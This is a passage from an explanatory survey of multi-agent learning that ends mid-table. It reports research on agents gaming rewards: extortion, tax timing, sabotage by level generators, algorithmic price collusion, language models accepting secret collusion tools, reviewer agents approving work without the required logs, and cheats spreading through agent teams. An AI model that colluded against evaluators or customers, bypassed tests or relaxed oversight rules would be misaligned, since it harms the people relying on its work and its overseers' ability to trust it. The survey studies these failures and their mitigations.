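In Cleanup, one of two LIO agents learned to clean while the other collected almost all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. Together they collected significantly more apples than ordinary learners, and nearly as many as a centrally controlled pair. The ordinary learners also learned to clean, but then competed for the apples.

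LIO's payments were almost free in Cleanup, which makes the comparison with gifting less fair and may explain some of LIO's advantage. The weight α was 0.0001, so a payment of 2 counted as a cost of only 0.0002, and LIO didn't charge even that to the payer's policy. Agents with ordinary gift actions paid the full amount. Yang and colleagues explain that a high cost early in training drives payments to zero before any agent has learned from them.

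Agents could also end up rewarding failed attempts at cleaning. The researchers periodically tested one reward-giving agent with three scripted partners. The first removed waste, the second fired its cleaning beam but missed, and the third moved around the river without cleaning. At several points in training, the agent gave much more reward for successful cleaning than for a miss. After 40,000 episodes, it was rewarding misses too. Its incentive function received a direct signal of who had fired the beam, but whether any waste had been removed could only be inferred from an image.

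Yang and colleagues suggest that the payer had forgotten the difference because its real partner now cleaned reliably. A partner that kept experimenting could discover that firing anywhere earned the reward. Earlier in training, one agent temporarily stopped cleaning, which they link to incentives for the wrong actions. They suggest making agents continue to try random actions so that payers keep seeing failures.

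The payer can also exploit the recipient. Yang and colleagues tested LIO in a prisoner's dilemma in which all rewards are zero or negative, and Christoffersen and colleagues used the same game.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Row defects** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

An agent gets 1 more reward by defecting, whatever its partner does, so the partner can make cooperation worthwhile by giving it more than 1 for cooperating. Two LIO agents rewarded each other and ended up close to mutual cooperation. A LIO agent paired with an ordinary learner rewarded its partner for cooperating and then defected. The pair's combined game reward was about −3, compared with −2 for mutual cooperation and −4 for mutual defection.

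If the payment was 1.5, the recipient gets −1.5 in total, which is better than the −2 from mutual defection, so it has no reason to stop. The payer gets 0, because this experiment did not deduct payments from the payer's reward. With the full payment deducted, it would get −1.5, still better than −2. Both agents can therefore do better than mutual defection under an arrangement that gives the designer a worse joint outcome than mutual cooperation. Yang and colleagues leave open how to prevent an agent from using incentives to exploit others. In their setup, recipients cannot refuse a payment.

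### Binding contracts

Christoffersen and colleagues let one agent propose a contract before the game starts. The contract sets out how much reward will move between the agents for each combination of state and actions, and it can include a transfer for signing. Any agent can veto the proposal. If all accept, the contract changes their rewards automatically for the rest of the game. Agents can still choose any action, but they can't avoid the transfers.

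In the prisoner's dilemma above, suppose the contract makes an agent that defects pay 1.5 to the other. If both defect, the payments cancel.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | −1, −1 | −1.5, −1.5 |
| **Row defects** | −1.5, −1.5 | −2, −2 |

Under the contract, each agent does better by cooperating, whatever its partner does. Two selfish agents have a reason to sign, because each gets −1 with the contract and −2 without it.

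Christoffersen and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If one agent proposes the contracts, all agents see the full state and the contracts can be detailed enough, then every *subgame-perfect equilibrium* produces the highest possible total reward. In such an equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing its policy from any point in the game onwards, which rules out threats that an agent would not want to carry out. The proof uses a contract that fines any agent that departs from the best joint policy. The fine is Rₘₐₓ/(1 − γ), where Rₘₐₓ is the largest reward available in one step and γ is the discount factor. With Rₘₐₓ = 1 and γ = 0.99, the fine is 100, the most an agent could earn in the whole game.

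The theorem guarantees a high total but not a fair division. The other agents will accept anything at least as good as what they would get without a contract, so the proposer can keep the entire gain. In the prisoner's dilemma, it can demand a signing payment of 1. It then gets −1 + 1 = 0, and its partner gets −1 − 1 = −2, the same as the partner would get from mutual defection. In the simplified river game, the river is equally clean whoever proposes the contract, but the cleaner gets nearly all of the 20 if it makes the proposal and almost nothing if the eater does.

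Letting several agents make proposals doesn't solve this. If an agent expects another to propose a contract later, it can first steer the game towards a state where it would do well without one, and then demand more for agreeing. Christoffersen and colleagues show that the total reward can then fall below the maximum.

In practice, agents also need contracts simple enough to learn, and simple conditions leave loopholes. Each contract in the experiments has one adjustable number. In Cleanup, it is the price per piece of waste, between 0 and 0.2. In Harvest, a game in which apples grow back faster when there are others nearby, an agent pays a fine for eating an apple with fewer than four neighbours, so it can eat one with exactly four for free, even if this slows regrowth. In a traffic game, an ambulance pays each car according to how far behind the ambulance it is at the merge, so a car can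 earn more by staying further back than necessary. The researchers don't report agents exploiting either loophole, and the ambulance could respond to cars staying too far back by offering a lower price.

Contracts worked well in tests with two, four and eight agents. In the prisoner's dilemma, they led to full cooperation, while agents trained separately or with gifts cooperated much less. In Cleanup with four or more agents, standard learning methods did not reliably find good contracts. The researchers therefore spent most of the training on randomly chosen contracts, so that agents learned how to play under each one before learning which to propose or accept. With this method, agents did at least as well as a centrally controlled team in almost all the more complex games.

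### When the payments stop

Agents trained with contracts are a clear case of reward-conditional cooperation. The contract is part of the state they observe, so they can tell exactly how much cooperation will earn, as in the audit example but with a perfect signal. The agents also need to be willing to defect without a contract, because nobody would pay a partner that was going to cooperate anyway. Christoffersen and colleagues didn't test what trained agents do if a contract lapses mid-game, but their theory predicts that selfish agents in the prisoner's dilemma would go back to defecting.

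In the prisoner's dilemma experiments with learned incentives, agents saw only what both players did in the previous round, so they couldn't tell in advance whether a payment was coming. If the payments stopped when an agent was no longer learning, its policy would stay the same and it would keep cooperating without them. An observer might easily conclude that the agent cared about its partner.

If the agent continued to learn, its cooperation would fade. Yang and colleagues derive a formula for an idealised version of the game. At each update, the recipient's probability of cooperating changes by

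k(c − d − 1),

where c is the payment for cooperating, d is the payment for defecting, and k depends on the learning rate and the discount factor. With c = 2 and d = 0, the probability rises by k each time. When both payments are zero, it falls by k. If 100 updates with payment took an agent from never cooperating to always cooperating, then 100 updates without payment would take it all the way back.

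Real agents will not follow this formula exactly, and the main experiments kept the incentives available throughout. In Escape Room, another of the games, one agent has to lose 1 unit of reward by pulling a lever so that another can leave and receive 10. The agents that pulled the lever were still receiving incentives at the end of training, so the results don't show how long they would have kept pulling it without incentives.

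### Shaping what a partner learns

An agent can also influence its partner without any special way to transfer reward, because its own cooperation is valuable to the partner. It can offer this cooperation on conditions. LOLA, the method from the first section that Foerster and colleagues developed, does this by looking one learning step ahead. An ordinary agent chooses its policy θ₁ to do well against the partner's current policy θ₂. A LOLA agent tries to increase

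V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂),

where V₁ is its expected return and Δθ₂ is the change it expects the partner to make at its next update.

In the first section's prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a partner learns to defect against an agent that always cooperates, but can learn to cooperate with one that plays tit-for-tat. An agent that takes this learning into account therefore has a reason to make its cooperation depend on the partner's, and LOLA agents arrive at tit-for-tat.

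Looking further ahead can lead an agent to exploit its partner. Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) introduced M-FOS in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*. It treats each episode as one move in a longer game and learns how its policy in one episode affects the partner's policy in later ones. They report that M-FOS learned to extort ordinary learners in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. When M-FOS agents trained against each other, they cooperated.

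William Press and Freeman Dyson had described this kind of extortion in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies that Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent* (2012). They showed that one player can force a fixed relation between the two average scores, whatever the other player does:

s₁ − 1 = χ(s₂ − 1).

Here s₁ is the extortioner's average score, s₂ is its partner's, and 1 is what each would get from mutual defection. The extortioner's gain over mutual defection is always χ times its partner's. With χ = 3, the extortioner can use the following rule.

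| Last round | Chance that the extortioner cooperates next | Change from its last action | Its own gain minus three times its partner's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 22/26 | −4/26 | 2 − 6 = −4 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 13/26 | −13/26 | −1 − 12 = −13 |
| Only the partner cooperated | 7/26 | +7/26 | 4 + 3 = 7 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third column counts cooperation in the last round as 1 and defection as 0. In every row, it equals the last column divided by 26. Over a long game, the changes in the third column must average zero, because the extortioner can't keep cooperating more and more often. The last column must therefore average zero too, so the extortioner's average gain is three times its partner's.

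If the partner always cooperates, the extortioner defects in 4 of every 11 rounds on average. Its average score is 3 + 2 × 4/11, or about 3.73, while the partner's is 3 − 3 × 4/11, or about 1.91. Their gains over mutual defection are 2.73 and 0.91. The partner would get only 1 by always defecting, so a learner that maximizes its own reward does best to cooperate fully, even though the split is unequal.

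Tit-for-tat is the same kind of strategy with χ = 1, which forces equal average scores. Both make cooperation the partner's best option, but they differ in how much of the gain the partner keeps.

### Is extortion gaming or good play?

Extortion is arguably just good play, and someone who wanted a tough negotiator would be pleased with it. The agent's reward is its own score, the rules allow it to defect, and it doesn't tamper with anything. Its partner also does better than it would under mutual defection. The pair's combined score is about 5.64, close to the 6 they would get from full cooperation and far above the 2 they would get from mutual defection.

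Extortion can be called gaming if the designer wanted the agents to work well together. The extortioner raises its own score from 3 to 3.73 by reducing its partner's from 3 to 1.91, so the pair loses about 0.36 per round. If both agents use extortion, each insisting on three times the other's gain, neither can gain anything and both get 1. Extortion also relies on a partner that gives in. A partner that always defected would lose 0.91 per round, but the extortioner would lose 2.73 and might learn to offer better terms.

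As with defection in the first section, whether extortion counts as reward hacking depends on what the designer wanted. An extortioner is a success for a company that built it to bargain with outsiders, but a case of reward hacking for a company that trained both agents to run its warehouse and mistakenly rewarded each for its own score.

### Timing income to lower tax

A central planner can also move reward between agents. *Deep mechanism design*, a 2025 review, describes how a planner might use incentives or penalties to encourage cooperation in social dilemmas. Taxes work similarly, and agents can learn to exploit the tax rules.

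*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022) simulates an economy in which workers gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses. Each simulation lasts ten tax years. The workers' reward rises with their money after tax and falls with their effort. A planner, which also learns by reinforcement learning, sets a tax rate for each income bracket at the start of every year, and the workers share the revenue equally. In one version, the planner's reward is the product of equality and productivity.

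High-income workers learned to move work, and therefore income, from one year to another, so they paid less tax than if they had earned the same average amount every year. *The AI Economist*, a post by Salesforce, the company behind the project, reports that this happened under the planner's own tax schedule and under rates from a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. It attributes the behaviour to *regressive* rates, which fall as income rises. Zheng and colleagues did not observe it under a schedule modelled on US federal income tax, whose rates rise with income.

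For example, a worker might earn 20 over two years, either as 10 each year or as nothing in the first year and 20 in the second.

| Tax schedule | Total tax on 10 and 10 | Total tax on 0 and 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% up to 10, then 10% | 8 | 5 |
| 25% on everything | 5 | 5 |
| 10% up to 10, then 40% | 2 | 5 |

When tax rates fall as income rises, the worker saves 3 by earning everything in one year, because half of its income is then taxed at 10%. It pays 3 more by doing this when rates rise with income.

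The planner's own schedule was not simply regressive. In the economy with four workers, it set the highest rates on incomes between 39 and 160 coins and the lowest in the brackets on either side. Workers can exploit this kind of schedule too, by varying their income between tax periods. Suppose the rate is 10% on the first 10 coins, 40% on the next 10, and 10% above that. A worker who earns 20 coins in each of two periods pays 10 in tax, while one who earns 10 and then 30 pays 7.

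MIT Technology Review (2020) described workers who reduced their productivity to qualify for a lower tax bracket and then increased it again. This description may fit part of the planner's schedule, but it is backwards for the simple case in which tax rates fall as income rises. In that case, a worker pays 40% of its income when it earns 10 and 25% when it earns 20, so the saving comes from the high-income year.

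Other workers bear some of the cost. In an economy of four, a worker that cuts its tax by 3 receives 0.75 less of the shared revenue, so it gains 2.25 overall, and each of the other three loses 0.75. The trick was also easy to copy. According to *The AI Economist* (2020), an earlier version of the paper, all the workers used the same neural network during training, so anything useful that one learned became available to the others.

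Zheng and colleagues distinguish shifting income between years from tax evasion, because the workers cannot hide income. The workers also act in their own interests, as the researchers trained them to. The weakness is in the tax rules, which depend on each year's income even though workers can choose when to earn it. Saez's formula doesn't account for this choice because it assumes a one-period economy. In a one-period test, the planner's tax rates nearly matched the formula's.

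The planner learns alongside the workers, so it can respond to their behaviour. In the four-worker economy, it beat Saez's formula by 12% on the product of equality and productivity, despite the tax gaming. That comparison doesn't measure how much the gaming lowered the planner's score. *TaxAgent* (2025) uses a language model as the planner and also reports better social outcomes than Saez's formula in simulation. The reliability of such results depends partly on whether the simulated taxpayers can move their income between years, because a schedule with falling rates will look safer if they can't.

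Taxing workers on their average income over the whole simulation would remove the advantage of timing. In the first example, the tax would be 8 either way. But the planner would have to wait until the last year to know what anyone owed, or collect provisional payments and correct them later.

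## Collusion against the party that keeps score

The workers that shifted their income to lower their tax each acted alone. Agents can also *collude*, which means raising their rewards together at the expense of the party the scoring should serve, such as the designer, a customer or whoever checks their work. Collusion can be hard to spot because the agents are cooperating, often very well, and only somebody outside the group loses.

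### Rewarding the gap between two players

An agent that practises on a few fixed levels of a game may fail on a new one. Dennis and colleagues proposed a way to generate better practice levels, called PAIRED, in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020). It involves three learning agents. The *protagonist* is the one that the researchers want to train, the *antagonist* plays the same levels, and a *level generator* creates them. The level generator's reward is the gap between the two players' scores, which *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) writes as

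regret = V(π_B) − V(π_A),

where V is a player's expected return on the level, π_B is the antagonist's policy and π_A is the protagonist's. Regret normally compares an agent with the best possible policy. Nobody knows that policy, so the antagonist stands in for it.

Rewarding the level generator only for the protagonist's failures would encourage impossible levels. PAIRED rewards it for the difference between the antagonist's score and the protagonist's, so a level that both players fail earns nothing. If the generator builds a course with a narrow ledge, on which the antagonist scores 80 and the protagonist 30, the generator earns 50, and the protagonist can use the course to learn to cross ledges. Once the protagonist also scores 80, the generator earns nothing from that course and has to find something else that the protagonist can't do.

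Now suppose that the level generator can treat the players differently. On flat ground both score 60, so the gap is 0. The level generator could push the protagonist over and hold the antagonist up, changing the scores to 10 and 90. It would then earn 80, more than it earned from the ledge, though neither player would have learned anything useful. Practice may not close the gap either, because the level generator can push harder whenever the protagonist improves.

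Something like this seems to have happened when Dennis and colleagues tried PAIRED in robotics. According to Dharna and colleagues, the level generator could change the resistance of a robot's joints while the robot was moving. Training failed, and the level generator appeared to apply noticeably stronger forces to the protagonist while making the task easier for the antagonist.

The researchers never established how the level generator told the players apart. Dharna and colleagues suggest that the two players had begun to visit different states, so the robot's current state revealed which one was controlling it. The antagonist might also have learned to identify itself by returning to states that the generator could recognise. This is speculation, and the account includes no measurements, so it is weaker evidence than the counts of sabotage in Hanabi.

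PAIRED relies on the level generator and the antagonist working together. *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web* (2021) explains that the protagonist learns to minimise its regret if those two coordinate and all three agents reach a Nash equilibrium. Otherwise, the protagonist only has to become as good as the antagonist, and its training stalls if the antagonist stops improving. Coordination is useful as long as both players face the same level, because the pair can then widen the gap only by finding things that the antagonist can do and the protagonist can't. In the robotics version, the level generator acted during play, so it could treat the two players differently. Choosing the forces in advance and applying the same ones to both players would prevent this.

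Even when both players face the same level, the gap between their scores can be misleading. *JaxUED* (2024), a software library that includes PAIRED, estimates regret as the antagonist's best score minus the protagonist's average score. Suppose two equally skilled players each make four attempts at a level that awards 0 or 10 on a coin toss. The antagonist's best score averages about 9.4 and the protagonist's average is 5, so the level generator earns about 4.4 even though the scores depend entirely on luck.

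*PACE* (2026) describes a later method, Prioritized Level Replay, which has no antagonist. It stores old levels and replays those that seem to offer the most to learn. Its developers left out the antagonist because training a second player is inefficient, but this also removes the partner that a level generator could favour.

### High prices without an agreement

Sellers' pricing programs can collude against customers. If two competing programs are each rewarded for their owner's profit, both gain by keeping prices high. Each owner gets what they wanted, so this is specification gaming only for someone who wanted competition, such as a marketplace that gave the programs to its sellers. Such collusion is also hard to address under competition law, which usually targets explicit agreements.

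Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether simple learning programs would raise prices on their own. They used *Q-learning*, in which a program keeps a table estimating the long-run profit from each action in each situation. Two programs acted as sellers and chose simultaneously from 15 prices. A situation consisted only of the last price each seller had charged, so each table covered 225 situations and had 3,375 entries. The programs began by choosing prices at random and gradually experimented less. They couldn't send messages and had no instructions to collude.

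Each session ran until neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 rounds, and the researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each setting. They measured the outcome by the *profit gain*,

Δ = (π − πᴺ)/(πᴹ − πᴺ),

where π is the average profit per seller, πᴺ is the profit in the Nash equilibrium of a single round, and πᴹ is the profit if the sellers acted as a monopoly. A value of 0 therefore means full competition and 1 means perfect collusion.

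The profit gain was between 70% and 90% for every combination of learning settings tested. In the main experiment it was 85% with two sellers, 64% with three and 56% with four. Under the paper's demand formula, two sellers would each earn about 0.223 per round if they competed and about 0.337 if they acted as a monopoly. A profit gain of 85% therefore means each seller earns about 0.32, which is 44% more than under competition.

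To find out why neither seller undercut the other, the researchers forced one to cut its price for a single round. The other usually cut its own price in response, and both then returned to their old prices, mostly within five to seven rounds. The forced cut reduced the first seller's total discounted profit in more than 95% of cases.

Suppose both sellers charge 1.78, one of the more common prices, and earn 0.323 each. A seller that drops to 1.62 earns about 0.355 that round, a gain of 0.032. If both then charge about 1.54, roughly as the programs did after a cut from this price, that seller earns only 0.250 in the next round. That is 0.073 less than it earned before the cut, a loss already more than twice the gain.

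Calvano and colleagues concluded that the programs had learned to punish undercutting. They also found that profits were lower when punishment couldn't work, which supports this conclusion. Programs without memory earned only slightly more than competitive profits. The profit gain also fell to 16% when the discount factor was 0.35, so that future losses mattered little. It rose again slightly at even lower values, which the theory doesn't predict. They attribute this rise to a side effect: the discount factor also affects how fast the programs learn.

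### Punishment or unfinished learning

High prices can also result from a failure to learn. Suppose keeping its price high is worth 6.4 to a seller in the long run, and undercutting its rival in the right way is worth 7. If the seller tried undercutting only a few times, while the rival was still choosing prices at random, it might estimate the value of undercutting at 6. It then keeps its price high and, once it stops experimenting, never gets the experience that would correct the estimate.

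Abada and Lambin argued in 2023 that imperfect exploration of this kind explains seemingly collusive prices better than clever strategy does. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) gives conditions under which Q-learning sellers with limited experimentation get stuck at high prices, and proves a minimum probability that this happens. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) describes a related explanation, *spontaneous coupling*, in which the sellers' estimates influence each other as they learn. Researchers have proved, in a simplified setting, that this collusion disappears if the programs update their estimates for all prices at once, including those they didn't choose. If the threat of punishment held prices up, better information about untried prices should matter less.

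Calvano and colleagues replied in 2023 by distinguishing *genuine* from *spurious* collusion. Collusion is genuine if a system of rewards and punishments sustains the high prices, and spurious if the programs have not learned that undercutting would be profitable. They accepted that some learning programs collude only spuriously, for example because their initial estimates are too optimistic. But they classified their own 2020 result as genuine because the programs responded to price cuts and charged less when they gave less weight to future profits.

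Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, tested this claim on 1,024 pairs of Q-learning sellers in the same simulated market. They reproduced the high prices and the response to a price cut. A forced cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs. They then switched off learning and ran further tests:

- When they forced one seller to *raise* its price, the other cut its own price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs, much as it did after an undercut.
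- They paired sellers with a scripted rival that would keep its price high until somebody undercut it and then charge the competitive price forever. Within four rounds, 77% of the sellers undercut it and lost its cooperation for good.
- They calculated the most profitable plan against each seller's actual strategy. Switching to it would have raised profits by 17.5% on average.

The last test is the most damaging to the punishment explanation. Calvano and colleagues had reported that both sellers played a best reply in about half of their sessions, and that even a clever opponent could gain very little from exploiting the trained programs. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found only one pair in which both sellers played an exact best reply. They think the results differ because the 2020 check covers a single price change followed by a return to the learned strategy, while a better plan may keep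 changing prices in ways that the rival doesn't punish effectively.

The other two tests are less decisive. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso acknowledge that a punishment strategy may react to any departure from the usual prices, including an increase. The sellers hadn't trained against the scripted rival, so their failure against it shows that their behaviour doesn't generalise, not that it failed to deter their training partners.

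The two groups largely agree about how the programs behave after a disturbance. Calvano and colleagues (2020) found that in 92% of sessions the programs returned to their usual prices from any starting point, and Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) found the same in 89% of pairs. Calvano and colleagues interpret this as cooperation restarting after a punishment. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso argue that a pair that always returns to the same prices would do so whatever had disturbed it, so the return is not evidence of punishment.

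Training also differed between the studies. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso retrained five pairs under the original stopping rule, the best plan still gained 10.4%. The sample is small, but it suggests that shorter training explains only part of the gap. The programs do discourage a simple price cut, but this doesn't explain why they never learn a better way to undercut.

Their cooperation also depends heavily on the partner. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso measured prices on a scale from 0 (competitive) to 1 (monopoly) and found 0.67 for sellers that had trained together and 0.13 for sellers from separate runs. This resembles the low cross-play scores in Hanabi, except that here the failure to cooperate benefits the customer. Replacing a competitor's program could therefore lower prices, though perhaps only temporarily. When Calvano and colleagues also swapped partners but let the programs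 keep learning, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then partly recovered over tens of thousands of rounds.

High prices are harmful whether sellers' software punishes undercutting or has just never learned to undercut well. Assad and colleagues found evidence of algorithmic collusion among German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available there in 2017. Firms rarely disclose how their software works, so it is difficult to tell which explanation applies to real sellers.

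### Language models as sellers

A language model can set prices without first filling in a table over hundreds of thousands of rounds. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes how Fish and colleagues tested whether such models reach prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. The researchers prompted the models to act as sellers and did not train them to collude. Later studies cite this work as showing that the models do reach such prices.

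Sellers can also avoid competition by dividing up markets. *Institutional AI* (2026) builds on a 2024 experiment in which language-model firms chose how much of several products to sell. The firms sought profit, remembered earlier rounds and could not talk to each other, yet they came to specialise in different products. Suppose two firms can each sell two products that are free to make, and the price of each product is 12 minus the total quantity sold. If both firms sell both products, each firm does best by selling 4 units of each product at a price of 4, and earns 32 from the two products. If each firm takes one product for itself, it sells 6 units at a price of 6, which is 50% higher, and earns 36.

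Collusion can also target the customer's own software. *Institutional AI* cites work by Affonso on "vertical tacit collusion", in which a shopping platform and its sellers separately learn complementary strategies. Together, these strategies exploit the biases of language models that shop for customers.

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) examines markets where sellers use different language models. Mixing models may disrupt collusion less than the Q-learning results suggest, since two different language models played fairly well together in the small Hanabi experiment described earlier.

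### Models offered an unfair advantage

In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered language models a chance to collude and recorded whether they took it. They did not train the models, which could refuse without penalty.

The experiments used two four-player games. In Liar's Bar, players put cards face down and make claims about them, and the next player can challenge a claim. Losing a challenge increases a player's risk of elimination. The second game was a text version of Cleanup in which players could also freeze a neighbour for five steps. In both games, one player was offered either a private communication channel or a strategic hint. The standard offer stated that the tool was secret and unfair to the other players. A player that accepted then chose a partner, and the tool became active only if the partner also agreed.

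Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time, but many of these offers did not lead to an alliance. GPT-4.1 accepted the hint every time but usually chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner. Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused, so only 3% of the offers produced an alliance.

Part of this willingness came from an instruction to maximise their survival and points. Without it, GPT-4.1's acceptance of the hint fell from 100% to 14% and DeepSeek-R1's from 100% to 24%. But GPT-4.1 still accepted the private channel every time, and the eight open-weight models did not change their answers.

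Only Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused the standard offer. Zeng and Rudzicz then described the same tools neutrally, without mentioning unfairness. They also offered analysis and guidance tools that were openly available to every player.

| Model | Private channel: unfair wording | Neutral wording | Strategic hint: unfair wording | Neutral wording | Fair tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 58% | 0% | 90% | 100% |
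| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 49% | 0% |

Four newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, also accepted the tools when they were described neutrally. Accepting a neutrally described tool is weaker evidence of bad intentions than accepting one explicitly described as unfair. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused even the tools that everyone could use, then accepted a secret channel when the description changed. Its refusals seem to have depended more on how the offer was worded than on whether the tool was fair.

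The high acceptance rates are also hard to generalize beyond games. Liar's Bar is a game about deception, so a model might reasonably treat an offered tool as part of the game. A model that accepts a secret advantage there might refuse to conspire against a real customer.

Zeng and Rudzicz studied how the tools were used in only four small models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, over three random seeds. Allies coordinated against the other players, and rewards became less equal. With the hint, the coordination was partly obedience, because in Liar's Bar the hint told allies to challenge the other players but not each other. The results with the private channel are more informative because the players wrote the messages themselves.

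### Approving work without checking it

Agents can start to work against an evaluator even if nobody offers them a special tool. In *PROVE*, Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied this with a test that Shi and colleagues had designed. Two language-model agents each complete a task, such as analysing code or searching data, and then review the other's work. They do this ten times and remember earlier rounds. The rules let an agent accept its partner's work only after receiving the complete log of how the partner did it. But the logs usually contain 3,000 to 17,000 characters, and in the main version of the test each agent can send only about 1,000. The complete log never arrives, so the rules require both agents to reject the work every time.

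The feedback instead encourages agents to accept work without the log. Both agents earn 10 points for each verdict that matches whether the work was correct, and about 87% of the work is correct. An agent without the log therefore expects 8.7 points from its own verdict if it accepts and 1.3 if it rejects. The instructions tell agents to maximise their reward while complying with the rule, but the reward doesn't depend on compliance. The problem gets worse as agents get better at their tasks, because rejecting their work is then wrong more often.

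In the first episode, the agents followed the rule. After being told a few times that they had wrongly rejected good work, many wrote private notes that relaxed the rule. Shi and colleagues found that both agents accepted work without the log at some point in 93.6% of runs across ten models. Nobody had trained or told the models to break the rule. They learned to do so from the feedback in their memory, without any change to their weights.

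Luo and colleagues compared the models on ten sets of tasks and counted the episodes in which both agents accepted without the log. The rate ranged from 14% for Gemma 4 31B to 85% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Claude Opus 4.6 solved the most tasks and had a rate of 82%.

Both papers call this collusion, but it may involve little coordination. Accepting earns an agent more reward for its own verdict whatever its partner does, so two agents could each learn to accept independently. Luo and colleagues' own results support this. Untrained agents accepted without the log in 72.5% of verdicts when paired with each other, and in 69% when their partner almost always rejected. The agents may each be gaming the same reward independently, whereas sellers that keep prices high need each other's cooperation.

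Other researchers have tried to detect collusion, including from a model's internal activity, which a later section discusses. Luo and colleagues instead trained agents not to do it. One option would be to penalise accepting bad work. Suppose an agent earns 1 for a correct verdict and loses 1 for a wrong one, with an extra penalty λ for accepting work that is wrong. If the partner is right with probability p, accepting without the log still earns more on average whenever

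λ < (4p − 2)/(1 − p).

The penalty has to exceed about 11 when p = 0.87 and 36 when p = 0.95, so a designer would have to keep raising it as the agents improved.

PROVE avoids this by making the reward depend on whether the log arrived.

| | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| **Log arrived, work correct** | +1 | −1 |
| **Log arrived, work wrong** | −1 | +1 |
| **No log** | −1 | 0 |

Rejecting is now better without the log, however reliable the partner is, and a correct verdict earns more than refusing to check when the agent has the log. The agents still saw the old, misleading feedback during training, and only the reward used to update their weights changed. Luo and colleagues also rewarded agents for solving their own tasks. After four training updates, agents with this extra reward solved 86.7% of tasks, compared with 80.8% for agents without it.

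They trained one model, Qwen3.6-27B, on 192 runs of six episodes each. In ten-episode runs on new tasks, the share of episodes in which both agents accepted without the log fell from 65% to 1%. Task success hardly changed, at 87.0% before training and 86.5% after. A trained agent paired with an untrained one accepted without the log in only 8.5% of its verdicts, which is also encouraging because agents can pick up bad habits from each other, as the next section describes.

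The trained model had a lower rate than all ten models in the original study, but that comparison favours it, because the others had no training on this test. The improvement was also smaller when messages were long enough to carry the log. In that setting, 33% of the trained model's verdicts accepted work without a complete word-for-word copy of the log, down from 47.5%. Some of these acceptances were harmless, since the log had arrived in a slightly different format or was nearly complete.

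PROVE needs a rule with evidence that a program can check and the agents can't fake. One example is a rule that an agent may approve code only after its tests have passed. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't cover rules whose evidence takes judgement to assess, and leave open whether training an agent on one rule would make it follow another.

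## How reward hacks spread through teams of language-model agents

Teams of language-model agents often share code, notes and plans, so an exploit that one agent finds can spread to the others as text. An agent that copies the exploit may gain nothing from others copying it too, so such copying differs from collusion for joint gain.

An agent can pick up an exploit from text without any change to its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), as did the agents that learned to approve work without checking it. Once one agent has an exploit, others can therefore copy it without further reward, though earlier training may have made them more likely to do so.

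### Copying an accepted cheat

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with programming problems that no agent could complete honestly. The agents could see and run a set of tests, but one test expected a wrong answer, so a correct program always failed it. Vaid told the agents not to bypass the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed, or report the faulty test. Vaid counted a submission as cheating if it broke the rule against bypassing tests in order to make the faulty one pass.

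Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 for three rounds and gave each agent a file of the code its team-mates submitted in the previous round. An automatic check labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't. Of the agents shown an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those shown only honest work.

That gap may overstate the effect of exposure, because the code came from live teammates. If a problem was easy to cheat on, an agent was more likely to see a teammate's cheat and also more likely to cheat without seeing one. Vaid avoided this in a later experiment by planting the cheats.

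| Model | No cheat in the record | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Seeing a single accepted cheat produced most of the effect in all three models. GPT-5.6 Luna also cheated often when it saw no cheats. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions that said code passing the visible tests would be accepted, which stated the condition for reward without mentioning cheating. Single agents that read this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents with an empty record and without the sentence cheated in 4 of 68.

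None of these agents learned from reward during the experiments, because their weights were fixed and an accepted submission brought them only a label. They were gaming an acceptance rule they had read about, and a habit of passing tests, acquired in earlier training, may have helped.

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Every OpenAI model that Vaid tested and two small open models cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat.

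The total of 20,111 agents makes the evidence look more varied than it is. Vaid counts an agent again in every round it plays, and GPT-5.6 Luna accounts for 16,129 of the total. The paper is also a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and Vaid declares a stake in a start-up that builds multi-agent simulations.

### Permission or a method

An accepted cheat could influence an agent in two ways. The agent might read the label as permission to break the rule, or the code might show it a method it wouldn't have found by itself. Three of the experiments, all with GPT-5.6 Luna, help to separate these two effects.

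| | No cheat in view | Cheat in view |
|---|---|---|
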